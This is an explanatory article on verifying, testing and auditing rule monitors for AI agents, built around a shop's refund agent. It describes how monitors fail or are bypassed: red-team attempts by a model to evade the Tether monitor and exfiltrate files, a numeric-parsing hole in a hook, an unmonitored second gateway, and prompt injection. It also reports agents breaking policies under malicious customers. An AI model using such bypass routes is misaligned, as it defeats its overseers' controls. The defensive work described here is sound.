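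A language model also writes the proofs. Lean checks every step, so if the model makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof instead of giving a false guarantee. If the model cannot find a proof, it proposes a counterexample, which Lean also checks. For example, suppose the shop wrote R5 in Tether with the rule for sending emails but without the one for attachments, and allowed any action that matched no rule. In a counterexample, the agent would look up an order with card details, write the details to a file and send the file to an outside address.

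The proofs cover Tether's abstract actions, so they hold on a real computer only if Tether correctly identifies which of these actions each command performs.

### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight is the most ambitious of these tools because it is meant for business rules and for people with no training in logic. It uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents and a solver to check them. According to CBINEWS, AWS claims that the service keeps agents within their limits at all times.

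According to the analyst Frank Dickson, who discusses AWS's documentation in CBINEWS, Greenlight searches every order of tool calls for a path that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Dickson calls such combinations the typical route to a data leak.

Looking up an order and sending an email are such a pair. Without R5, a solver would find a path in which the agent looks up an order, receives the card details and emails them to an outside address. R5 blocks the last step.

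A solver can cover every order of tool calls without listing them all. For R5, the only relevant part of the history is whether the agent has read payment details in this conversation, so the solver can check what each tool call does in each of those two cases. Running totals are harder because they can take a huge number of values. The solver then needs either an argument by induction, as in the repaired R1, or a limit on the number of calls, which may cause it to miss a longer path.

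Dickson does not explain which of these methods Greenlight uses. Until AWS clarifies this, the shop should not rely on Greenlight to find the three $200 refunds. The shop can test the service by entering the old R1 and R2 with the owner's expectation and checking whether the refunds appear as a counterexample.

According to Pogorelec, Greenlight also lets teams see which scenarios and recorded tool calls a proposed change would block before they accept it. That shows whether the change is too strict. The shop would also need to know what the change newly allows, especially since Greenlight can propose rule updates based on records of an agent's recent activity. If the agent has often requested something the policy denies, the proposed update may permit it. A fixed boundary like the finance director's would catch an update that allowed too much.

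There is little independent evidence about Greenlight. Dickson considers it real progress that the service checks the rules before they reach an agent, but he bases this on the design and documentation, not on test results. The large companies that AWS names were mostly evaluating the service or planning to use it. Sistla and colleagues, an outside team, wanted to compare Tether with Dogwood running in Strands Box, an AWS sandbox to which Greenlight can deploy its rules. They could not run their benchmarks there because the sandbox has a restricted command line and does not support arbitrary Linux programs. These limits would be a problem for a coding agent, but they matter little for the shop's agent with four tools.

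### When the solver gives no answer

Some checks end without a proof or a counterexample, as Dickson notes about Greenlight. A related AWS service checks language models' answers against a formal policy. According to its documentation, it returns "TOO_COMPLEX" when a question exceeds its processing limits, often because the policy has too many interacting rules or contains non-linear arithmetic.

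Arithmetic is non-linear when, for example, it multiplies two unknown numbers. The shop's current rules only add and compare amounts, but a rule that set the refund for a damaged delivery at the number of broken items times the unit price would be non-linear. A solver may well handle that rule for a few items and ordinary prices, but it may run out of time if a policy contains several such multiplications.

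The drafter can often rewrite the question. One way is to add realistic limits, such as at most 20 items per order, and check each number of items separately. The product then becomes a fixed number times one unknown, which is easy to solve. Another is to have the order system calculate the amount and pass it to the monitor as a single fact. The solver can then finish, but because the question no longer includes how the amount relates to the items, it may return combinations that could never occur. The drafter can also leave out rules that are irrelevant to the question. Leaving out a permission could hide a gap, though, so the drafter must first show that the permission never applies to the requests in question. Leaving out a prohibition such as R4 is safer in a search for unwanted behaviour, since removing it can only allow more, so if the solver finds no violation without R4, there is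 none with it.

If none of this works, the shop can test many individual requests, but it should record the result as a test, not a proof, and should not release the rule as though the check had passed. Google designed its verifier so that an "Inconclusive" result does not stop a software release with a false alarm, but a team that looks only at failed checks could then release an unverified rule. The shop should configure its automated release process to stop on an undecided result and keep the previous rules in force until the policy's owner decides what to do.

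A proof is also worthless if its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a drafter checks refunds on new orders by assuming *u* = 0, and a colleague later adds *u* > 250 to study large totals. No request meets both conditions, so the solver finds no violation of any expectation, however bad the rules are. Drafters can catch this by first checking that the solver can find at least one request that satisfies the assumptions alone.

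## Testing the rules and preparing the audit

A solver checks only the formal rules, whereas a test also covers the tools, data sources and people they depend on. The analyst Frank Dickson gives examples in CBINEWS, based on AWS's documentation for Greenlight. The proofs assume that tools report their actions accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also misses any other spelling. The shop could easily have this second problem. If the payment service filed a customer under "4471" and the staff's older software used "C-4471", the 30-day total in R4 would leave out refunds by staff. The proof about R4 would still be correct, but the customer could receive more than $1,000.

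### Cases agreed with the owner

The shop starts with example cases. The policy's owner decides the right outcome for each case before seeing what the monitor does, because people easily accept an answer already in front of them.

| Case | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verified customer asks for $250.00, the first refund on the order | Allow | R1 |
| The same customer asks for $250.01, with no approval | Deny | No rule permits it |
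| The order has had $200 in refunds, and a manager approves another $100 | Allow | R2 |
| The customer has received $900 this month and asks for $100 on a new order | Allow | R1 |
| The same customer asks for $100.01 | Deny | R4 |
| A manager approves $300 for one customer, and the agent requests it for another | Deny | No rule permits it |
| The agent has read card details and emails the customer | Deny | R5 |
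| An hour after a safety report, the customer has no refund | Staff call within 15 minutes | R3 |

Testers run these cases in a copy of the whole system, with the real identity and approval services and a dummy payment service. The sixth case requires them to obtain a real approval, so it also tests whether the approval system records which customer the approval is for.

A company can also use such cases to improve its rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a way to refine a formal policy using tests that customers write in natural language. But once somebody has adjusted a policy until it passes a set of tests, passing them is no longer good evidence that the policy is right in other cases. The shop should withhold perhaps a third of its cases from the drafter and run them only at the end.

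### Altering the rules to test the tests

The rules may pass every test because they are correct or because the tests are weak. To find out, the shop uses mutation testing: it plants mistakes in copies of the rules and checks whether any test fails. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes such alterations for access rules. One turns a permission into a prohibition. Another adds a rule for requests that the policy had left to its default, which shows whether the tests check the default. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists two measures of test quality: the share of rules that the test requests involve, and the share of altered policies that the tests catch.

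| Alteration | Case that should fail |
|---|---|
| R1 allows totals below $250 instead of up to $250 | A $250.00 refund |
| R1 no longer requires a positive amount | A refund of −$200 |
| R2 no longer requires an identity check | An approved $300 refund to an unverified customer |
| R4 also blocks a total of exactly $1,000 | A $100 refund after $900 |
| A new rule permits any refund to a verified customer | A $250.01 refund without approval |
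| Somebody deletes R6 | None |

The eight cases above would not detect the second and third alterations, so the shop has to add two more. A solver can find these by comparing the altered rules with the originals. Deleting R6 changes no decision because R6 is redundant, so tests that check only decisions cannot detect the deletion.

The result depends on which mistakes the testers plant. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks access policies extracted from documents. They planted 918 structural faults in the policies, and the program caught 99.7% of them, including all 438 that would have widened somebody's access. But it caught only 37.7% of the plausible mistakes they planted that widened access. The shop should therefore plant mistakes that a drafter might really make, and give most weight to those that would release money.

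### Fuzzing the layer that interprets actions

A monitor applies its rules to a description of an action, so another program must first translate what the agent did into that description. If the translation is wrong, the monitor can apply a correct rule to the wrong facts. Fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, is a good way to look for such errors.

Sistla and colleagues fuzzed the part of Tether that works out what a command did from its requests to the operating system:

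1. A generator draws up a plan of file operations, such as copying an inventory to a temporary file, copying that file into a report and uploading the report.
2. It derives the correct list of actions directly from the plan.
3. It also turns the plan into a real script, choosing at random how to carry out each step. For example, a script can copy a file with the usual command, by passing the data through several programs, or by having the kernel transfer it.
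4. Tether runs the script and infers its own list of actions.
5. The monitor evaluates both lists under the same policy and starting labels. If the decisions or the final labels differ, Tether has misread the script.

The researchers also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get around Tether in ten tasks. In five it had to smuggle out a confidential file, and in the other five it had to change a protected one. Fuzzing and these attacks exposed several bugs. For example, an early version did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. Over three versions, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero.

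The shop's agent makes structured calls, so there is less to interpret, but the translation can still fail. Shaw (2026) built a monitoring system, Oathpost, and tested it in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*. It can check a call inside the agent's program, at a tool gateway, in a web proxy or in a "hook", a script that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw sent hand-written cases and 1,360 generated ones through all four points.

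The generated cases exposed one serious defect. A rule limited a search tool to 100 results, and one call requested 10³⁰. Three of the checkpoints blocked the call, but the hook could not convert the number and never checked the call against the policy. Under a strict setting, the hook blocked the call but recorded no decision. Under the default setting, it did not stop the call. Any whole number of about nine quadrillion (2⁵³) or more had the same effect. Only five of the generated cases contained such a number, but an attacker who knew about the defect could trigger it every time.

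Shaw also planted faults in the checkpoint code, some of which dropped an argument from the call. In 97 of 217 such cases the decision stayed the same, and the tests detected the fault only because they also compared the recorded request. At the shop, losing the order number might not affect the first refund on an order, but the running total for the next one would be wrong. Testers should therefore compare the whole record, including the rule that produced the decision. This would also reveal that somebody had deleted R6, since the refund would still fail but R6 would no longer appear as the reason.

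The shop should test the gateway with generated refund requests that include huge, negative and fractional amounts, amounts written as text, missing fields and two values for the same field. The test report should also list the cases that testers could not run. In Shaw's study, the test set-up could not send 77% of the cases through the hook, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the tests.

### Replaying past refunds

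Replay means running the new rules on recorded requests to see what the decisions would have been. The shop has years of records of refunds made by its staff. For each refund, testers need the facts as they stood at the time, such as the customer's total in the 30 days before it. If they used today's total, they would test R4 on the wrong numbers.

Past refunds include unusual but legitimate cases that nobody would have thought to invent. If R4 would have blocked 40 refunds last December, the owner can look at those 40 and decide whether the limit is too low for Christmas. But the staff never asked customers for one-time codes, so these records can't test the identity check in R1. Some past refunds were mistakes, so a difference between the rules and the record doesn't always mean the rules are wrong.

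Replaying an agent's recorded conversations also can't show what would have happened after the rules blocked a call, because the agent would have received a refusal and might have tried something else. The first blocked call in each conversation is therefore the most informative.

### A trial without enforcement

AgentCore's log-only mode records decisions without enforcing them. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, it can cover the whole policy, or a single new rule while the other rules stay in force. It counts how often the new rule applied and how often it would have changed the decision. AWS also offers this mode for rules that depend on earlier events, such as R5.

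If the whole policy is in log-only mode, the system still pays out refunds that the policy forbids. Before launch, the shop should have the agent propose refunds and a member of staff issue them. The shop can then also compare each of the monitor's decisions with a human judgement.

As AWS says, if the count of changed decisions stays at zero, enforcing the new rule will not block current traffic. But a zero count can mislead a company that is replacing a permission with a stricter one. Suppose the shop were already running the old R1 and R2 and tested the repaired versions in log-only mode. The old permissions would still allow every refund that the new ones allow, so the count would be zero. The test would not show which refunds the shop would lose by deleting the old rules. To see them, the drafter can write a temporary prohibition that covers exactly what the new version would block,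 such as unapproved refunds that take an order above $250, and run it in log-only mode.

AWS also warns that some log-only evaluations may be incomplete, and it counts these separately. The shop should check that this count is zero before relying on the other count. The trial also has to last long enough to cover unusual periods, such as the returns after Christmas, so two quiet weeks in February are not enough.

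### Counting wrong decisions

The shop needs two error rates:

- The wrongly allowed rate is the share of actions that the monitor should have blocked but allowed.
- The wrongly blocked rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocked.

The owner must use the purpose of the policy to judge what the monitor should have done. If testers judged by the formal rules, a monitor that applied them correctly would score zero on both measures, however bad the rules were. Staff must also review a sample of the allowed refunds, because customers are unlikely to report receiving too much money.

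Suppose the trial covers 10,000 refund requests, and the owner decides that the monitor should have blocked 50 of them:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests it should have blocked | 48 | 2 | 4% wrongly allowed |
| 9,950 legitimate requests | 199 | 9,751 | 2% wrongly blocked |

Together, these figures mean the monitor is right 98% of the time, but a monitor that allowed every request would have been right 99.5% of the time. When forbidden requests are this rare, accuracy alone doesn't show how well a monitor detects them.

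Only 48 of the 247 requests the monitor blocked (19%) were blocked correctly. Sistla and colleagues warn that even a monitor with a low error rate will mostly block honest users if attacks are rare, an effect known as the base-rate fallacy. The staff who handle the blocked refunds may then get used to approving them without much scrutiny, so reducing wrongly blocked refunds also helps security.

### What a test without violations shows

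Suppose the agent and its monitor complete 1,000 test actions without breaking the policy. Let *p* be the true probability that an action breaks it, and assume that the actions are independent. The chance of a clean test is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true violation rate could therefore be about 0.3%. If it were, the chance that the next 1,000 actions would all comply would be (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

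Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used similar arithmetic when launching Greenlight. In his example, a 0.1% error rate per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps (the figure is closer to 37%). A test of 1,000 actions that finds no errors cannot rule out an error rate three times as high.

For other numbers of actions, a good approximation is to divide three by the number of clean tests:

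| Clean independent actions | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance that the next 1,000 all comply at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 97% |

Real test actions are rarely independent. If the 1,000 actions come from 50 conversations, and each conversation tends to go entirely right or entirely wrong, the test provides closer to the evidence of 50 independent actions, so the true rate could still be almost 6%. In the attacks on Tether, the model had up to 15 attempts at each of ten tasks. Even if all 150 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be about 2% after zero successes.

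The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. An attacker looks for a request that the system handles wrongly and then repeats it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers' requests is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack.

The shop has a proof for the limits in R1, so it doesn't need to estimate an error rate for them. It does need to estimate how often the model that labels safety reports misses one, because no proof covers that model. If the shop receives 60 safety reports a year and the model labels all of them correctly, the model's true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. Testers can write more reports, but the model may recognise invented ones more easily than real ones.

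### What the auditor should receive

The auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim that the agent stays within its policy, so the evidence needs to include failures and assumptions as well as successes.

| Item | What the shop should include |
|---|---|
| Source policy | The staff handbook, the terms of sale and notes from interviews, with dates |
| Rule-to-clause mapping | The sentence behind each formal rule, and for every other sentence, who or what enforces it |
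| Versions and approvals | The exact versions of the rules, schema, monitor, tools, model and prompt, and who approved the rules and when |
| Properties proved | Each property in English and as a formula, with the files needed to run the check again |
| Assumptions | For example, that refund totals are never negative and that the agent can reach the payment service only through the gateway |
| Unresolved queries | Every check that ended undecided, and what the shop did about it |
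| Test results | Failed cases, cases that testers could not run, altered rules that no test caught, and both error rates |
| Exceptions | Who may waive which rule, for how long and why, including the staff call that replaces a late refund under R3 |
| Triggers for a new review | Any change to the rules, tools, schema or models, any serious incident, and a fixed date |

Companies often leave out the assumptions behind their results. Dickson praises AWS because its documentation for Greenlight lists what each result depends on, including how numbers are rounded. For instance, one permission check covers only the gateway that the user names, so it does not rule out the agent reaching another.

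The auditor also needs a record of each decision the system makes after launch. AWS says that AgentCore logs every decision. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants its agents to record the reasons for every decision, because a lender needs to know why a loan passed.

Such a log should make tampering visible. Each Oathpost entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an entry that is later altered no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. But this can't reveal an action that never produced an entry, as happened with the very large numbers in Shaw's tests. The auditor should therefore compare the log with the payment service's records. Every refund the agent issued should match exactly one decision to allow it.

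The auditor should also repeat some of the work, for example by rerunning two of the proofs and adding a few test cases of their own.

### Machine-readable audit formats

If the audit file consists of ordinary documents, someone must check by hand that it still matches the running system. A machine-readable file lets a program do part of that check whenever the rules change.

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US standards institute NIST, is the best-established format of this kind. It covers general security controls, such as "the system limits access to authorised users", along with descriptions of how a system meets them, assessment plans and results. Its main user is the US government, whose FedRAMP programme for approving cloud services worked with NIST on the format. OSCAL can record that a refund rule exists and passed its tests, but it can't express the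 rule in executable form.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a format specifically for AI agents. A policy card is a structured text file with sections for the agent's rules, obligations, exceptions, monitoring and changes, among others. In simplified form, its entry for R2 might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "AR-R2",
  "subject": "support_agent",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "resource": "customer_account",
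  "condition": "amount > 0 && order_total > 250
                && verified && approved",
  "effect": "allow",
  "evidence_required": ["identity_check", "approval"]
}
```

Here "order_total" includes the new refund. The effect can also be "deny" or "require_escalation". Each exception must name its approver, give a reason and have a time limit. A validator checks, for example, that the company keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews, so that reviewers can read them before they are deleted.

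The validator checks whether the card is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true. The condition in each rule is plain text, so a solver cannot analyse it until it is translated. The shop should therefore generate the card from its Cedar rules instead of maintaining two versions by hand. Mavračić's examples from finance, healthcare and defence illustrate the format but are not evidence that anybody uses it. A company that sells to the US government has a stronger reason to learn OSCAL, because an official body backs it, while policy cards are one author's proposal.

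### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A shop's refund agent would not normally be high-risk, but a bank's agent that decides who gets a loan would be.

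Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must:

- run a risk-management process and control the quality of the data used to train and test the system
- test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance
- write technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports
- build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system
- make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure, and give its users instructions
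- set up a quality-management system
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies and attach the CE mark.

For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, so the review triggers in the audit file parallel a legal requirement. Policy cards include references to the Act's provisions on technical documentation and on monitoring after a system goes on sale, but filling in those references doesn't show that the system complies.

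A provider can include a formal proof in the technical documentation as evidence that a particular safeguard works. The Act does not require such proofs, and a provider that has one must still carry out testing.

Regulators in other fields already give proofs an official role. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the rules for aircraft software, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a formal model of the security policy at its two highest levels. These precedents concern conventional software, and it is unclear how much weight an assessor would give to a proof about an AI agent's rules. A provider should get the assessor's agreement before replacing any test with a proof.

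## What a verified rule set guarantees and what it does not

A proof about the shop's rules is a proof about formulas. To turn it into a claim about real refunds, the shop needs four premises:

- The formal rules express the policy.
- The monitor implements the rules.
- Every relevant action passes through the monitor.
- The facts that the monitor receives are true.

If all four premises are true, the agent never executes a forbidden action. Suppose it did issue a forbidden refund. The request passed through the monitor, so the monitor must have allowed it. The monitor implements the rules, so the rules allowed the refund on the facts the monitor received. Those facts were true and the rules express the policy, so the policy allowed the refund too, which contradicts the assumption that it was forbidden. Any forbidden refund therefore means that at least one premise was false.

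The solver's checks show that the rules meet the expectations the owner wrote down, which supports only the premise that the rules express the policy. Other proofs support the premise about the monitor. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for policies in Lean and proves that every call the monitor allows satisfies the formal policy. The paper then states the remaining premises as conditions: people have reviewed the policy, the monitor's observations match the real state of the system, and every tool call that matters goes through the monitor.

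Proving one premise still leaves the conclusion uncertain. If the shop thinks each of the four premises has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all four are true is at least 100% − 4 × 2% = 92%. Proving that the monitor implements the rules would raise that minimum only to 94%, so after a certain point the shop gains more by checking its data and its network than by proving more about its software.

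### Rules that miss part of the policy

Platzer's objection, that nobody can prove a translation from English correct, applies to the first premise. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how large the resulting gap can be. A language model compiled the written policies of an airline and a retailer into rules, which an ordinary program enforced. In the retail test, 40 of the 582 changes that the agent made still broke a clause in a separate reference version of the policy. The program has no discretion, so those changes got through because a rule was missing or too weak, or because the program had the wrong facts.

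The measured violation rate depends on how people read the policy. The airline's agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. Without protection, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy if each change needs its own confirmation, but only 36.8% did if one confirmation can cover a batch of changes.

Even a correct reading can fail on a detail such as spelling. Suppose the shop prohibits refunds when the product category is "gift card". A new supplier's catalogue uses "giftcard", so the prohibition doesn't apply and R1 permits the refund. The proof that no refund for a "gift card" can pass is still valid, but it doesn't cover this product. Prohibitions that depend on exact text need more care than permissions that do, because the same mismatch in a permission would only block a refund.

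### A monitor that departs from the rules

A proved monitor still depends on other software. Sistla and colleagues list what a user of Tether has to trust, including the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, the network proxy and Lean's compiler. A flaw in any of these could let a forbidden action through even if every proof is correct.

Numbers are another source of differences. According to AWS, the AgentCore gateway limits decimal values to four places, so if the shop started selling abroad, a rule could not use the exact value of an exchange rate with five decimal places. The payment service should convert the amount and pass the monitor a whole number of cents.

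### A second gateway

Suppose the marketing department sets up its own gateway for an agent that sends vouchers, and connects the payment service to it. If the support agent's login also works there, that agent can issue refunds that bypass the shop's monitor. The proofs remain correct because they cover only the rules at the original gateway, and reading those rules would not reveal the problem.

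This premise is probably the one most likely to become false after launch. Changing a rule requires the owner's approval, but any team that connects a new tool may open another route without knowing the rules exist.

### An identity check that returns the wrong answer

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank's agent with an identity tool. The tool takes an account number and returns a "verified" value of true or false. A rule can require the value to be true, but neither the rule nor the solver can check whether the value is correct.

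Rules that draw on separate sources of facts limit the damage when one source fails. If a fault makes the shop's identity service accept any code for an afternoon, R1 will allow refunds to impostors. But R1 still limits unapproved refunds to $250 per order, and R4 still limits refunds to $1,000 per customer account in 30 days, because both limits use the payment service's records. Impostors with access to 300 accounts could take up to $300,000. Without R4, the loss would depend on how many orders those customers had placed.

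Missing facts can be as harmful as false ones. For example, a rule might grant a permission if a customer is not on a fraud list. If the list fails to load and the software treats "no answer" as "not on the list", even customers on the list qualify. LeanGuard avoids this by treating a missing fact as an error and denying the call.

### The assumptions behind Greenlight's results

AWS documents similar assumptions for Greenlight. The analyst Frank Dickson, in CBINEWS, recommends treating each result of the form "verified, provided that ..." as a list of things the company still has to check. For the shop, the list could look like this:

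| Assumption in AWS's documentation, according to Dickson | How it could fail at the shop | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools report correctly what they did | The identity service accepts a wrong code | Enter wrong codes every day and confirm that the service rejects them |
| The rule or the tool call shows who is a manager | Somebody leaves management but keeps the role in the approval system | Compare the approval system with the staff list every week |
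| Values have the spelling that the rule uses | A catalogue uses "giftcard" | Have the monitor refuse any category outside a fixed list |
| The result covers only the runtime and gateway that the user named | Marketing connects the payment service to a second gateway | Have the payment service accept the agent's refunds from one gateway only |
| Numbers round in the documented way | A rule uses an exchange rate | Use whole cents |

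Dickson also advises companies to keep a person involved in any irreversible action until they trust the rules. The shop can rarely recover a refund after paying it, so it would start by requiring staff approval for all refunds and later drop that requirement for small ones.

### Aims, text and permitted harm

The guarantee covers only the actions the agent executes, not those it attempts. If the rules block every forbidden refund, an agent that proposes fifty a day produces the same payment record as one that proposes none. In tests on customer-service tasks, LeanGuard blocked 1,702 tool calls, including 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation. The shop should review its own blocked calls, because a sudden rise may mean that someone is manipulating the agent or that a rule is too strict.

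The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's text either. In the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, agents often told customers something false, which can be expensive for a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. AWS offers Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answers with a formal policy, and suggests them for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. But it states that they offer no protection against prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in text the model reads).

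Permitted actions can also do harm. Yu and colleagues attacked a banking agent whose rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. In 288 test runs, no money reached the attacker's account. But in eight of them, the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested and the user had not. The policy permitted it because the user had paid the recipient before. With another model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs.

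This weakens Matt Garman's argument for Greenlight, which he based on a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps. Many errors break no rule. For example, the agent may stay within every limit but refund the toaster when the customer returned the kettle. If nine in ten errors are of this kind, and the monitor catches all the others and the agent corrects them, the error rate falls only to 0.09%. The chance of 1,000 correct steps rises from 37% to 41%.

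### Why prohibitions are easier to enforce than obligations

The shop's monitor can only allow or block calls, so it cannot make the agent pay a refund that R3 requires. A crashed agent cannot break a prohibition, but it will break R3 as soon as a safety report is an hour old.

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A program breaks a safety property at a particular moment, so the monitor can stop it just before, but there is no such moment when a rule requires something good to happen eventually.

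R3 has a deadline, so any violation happens at a specific moment, but stopping the agent at minute 59 would not prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) explains this by separating events that a monitor can prevent, such as a refund, from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Edit Automata* that a program can do more if it can start actions as well as stop them. The shop could have its timer request the refund after 50 minutes if the agent has not done so. The other refund rules would still apply to that request, so the timer cannot guarantee a refund either.

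With the fallback from the conflict check, the shop can make a weaker promise that a customer who reports a safety defect gets a refund or a phone call within 75 minutes. Keeping this promise depends on the labelling model detecting the report, the timer working and somebody being on duty. Unlike the premises behind R1, the staffing condition can fail on any busy afternoon.

### Rules in the prompt

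*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent on tasks designed to provoke policy violations. The agent carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of the tasks when its prompt did not include the policy. Adding the policy to the prompt made this far less frequent, but many violations remained.

How well a prompt works depends heavily on who is talking to the agent. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, the agents had the store's policy in their prompts. With ordinary customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules on using tools in 93% of retail tasks and GPT-5 in 92%. With malicious customers, Sonnet's rate fell to 24% and GPT-5's to 71%. There were only 17 malicious retail tasks and both models are from 2025, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop. A company that tests a prompt only on ordinary customers will overestimate how well it works under attack.

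### A second model as judge

Another option is to have a second model judge each action. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such service, which Google released in preview in November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain language. Before a tool call runs, a judge model checks it against those rules and against the user's request. If the call fails either check, the service replaces the agent's whole response with a denial message and logs the verdict with the judge's reasons.

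In Google's example, a finance team's agent can read files, send email and delete drafts. A single policy restricts quarterly results to company addresses until the company publishes them. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

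The shop's formal rules have nothing equivalent. If a customer asks only for a return label and the agent proposes a $200 refund, R1 allows it. A judge that reads the conversation could detect the mismatch. It could also apply instructions that are hard to formalise, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer asks for it.

But the judge can be wrong. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends that companies try it without enforcement before relying on it. The judge also receives only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so it could not apply R4 unless somebody supplied the customer's 30-day total. The service does not evaluate streamed responses, which reach the user piece by piece as the model writes them.

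### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Kamath and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-32B, under four arrangements. The first three columns of results cover retail tasks, and the times are averages over ordinary retail and airline tasks:

| Arrangement | Followed the rules, ordinary customers | Completed the task within the rules | Did what a malicious customer wanted | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
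| Policy in the prompt only | 38% | 26% | 14% | 333 s |
| Second model as judge (DynaGuard) | 77% | 10% | 20% | 494 s |
| Handwritten rules (AgentSpec) | 84% | 37% | 2% | 409 s |
| Rules checked by a solver (Agent-C) | 100% | 53% | 0% | 480 s |

The judge made the agent follow the rules more often, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks and was no safer with malicious customers. The gap between 14% and 20% is three runs out of 51, which may be chance. But DynaGuard is a small model, and a stronger judge would probably do better. The judge in Claude Code's Auto Mode caught about nine in ten harmful runs in the comparison with Tether. Training a model as a guard also works better than putting the policy in the agent's prompt. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the trained guard cut successful violations by 44%, to 8.2%, on cases like those in its training, and by 40%, to 7.9%, on unfamiliar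 ones. The two had slightly different tasks, because the guard judged fixed proposals while the agent with the policy in its prompt could revise its own actions.

Judges also take time and cost money. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard's judge, which reads the whole conversation before every change, and it made the average airline conversation take 74% longer. Their own rules took microseconds to check and needed no model.

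Agent-C's perfect score covers only the rules it enforces, so tests with a separate measure are more informative. In NOMOS's airline test, the share of changes that broke the reference version of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but completed tasks more consistently over repeated attempts.

Sankar and colleagues used a language model to check conversations for breaches of the written policy, including parts that their formal rules omit. The model flagged a breach in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it, even though LeanGuard had blocked every call that the formal rules forbid. Some of these findings may be the model's mistakes, but others are probably breaches of requirements that nobody had formalised. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 68.9% when LeanGuard only blocked forbidden calls. It was 70.9% when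 LeanGuard also reported which rule the call broke, and the difference from 72.7% may be due to chance.

Rules can look better than they are if a test measures only how well they stop attacks. In a second test, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had no permission to change any data, so their success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. To avoid misleading results of this kind, Kang and colleagues included 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse and 26 in which it should change a booking.

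The NOMOS banking test reports both sides too. It included Progent, a system in which a model writes a new set of permissions for each task:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 tasks, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. One of the legitimate payments NOMOS blocked was for a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rule blocks any such payment because an attacker could have altered the bill, so the company would have to confirm the number with the user.

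Some systems ask the user a question instead of blocking an action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a question as a miss if the action was forbidden and as a false alarm if it was safe. This is strict but sensible for an agent meant to work alone. Counting every question as a success would favour systems that ask all the time.

### Formal rules combined with a judge

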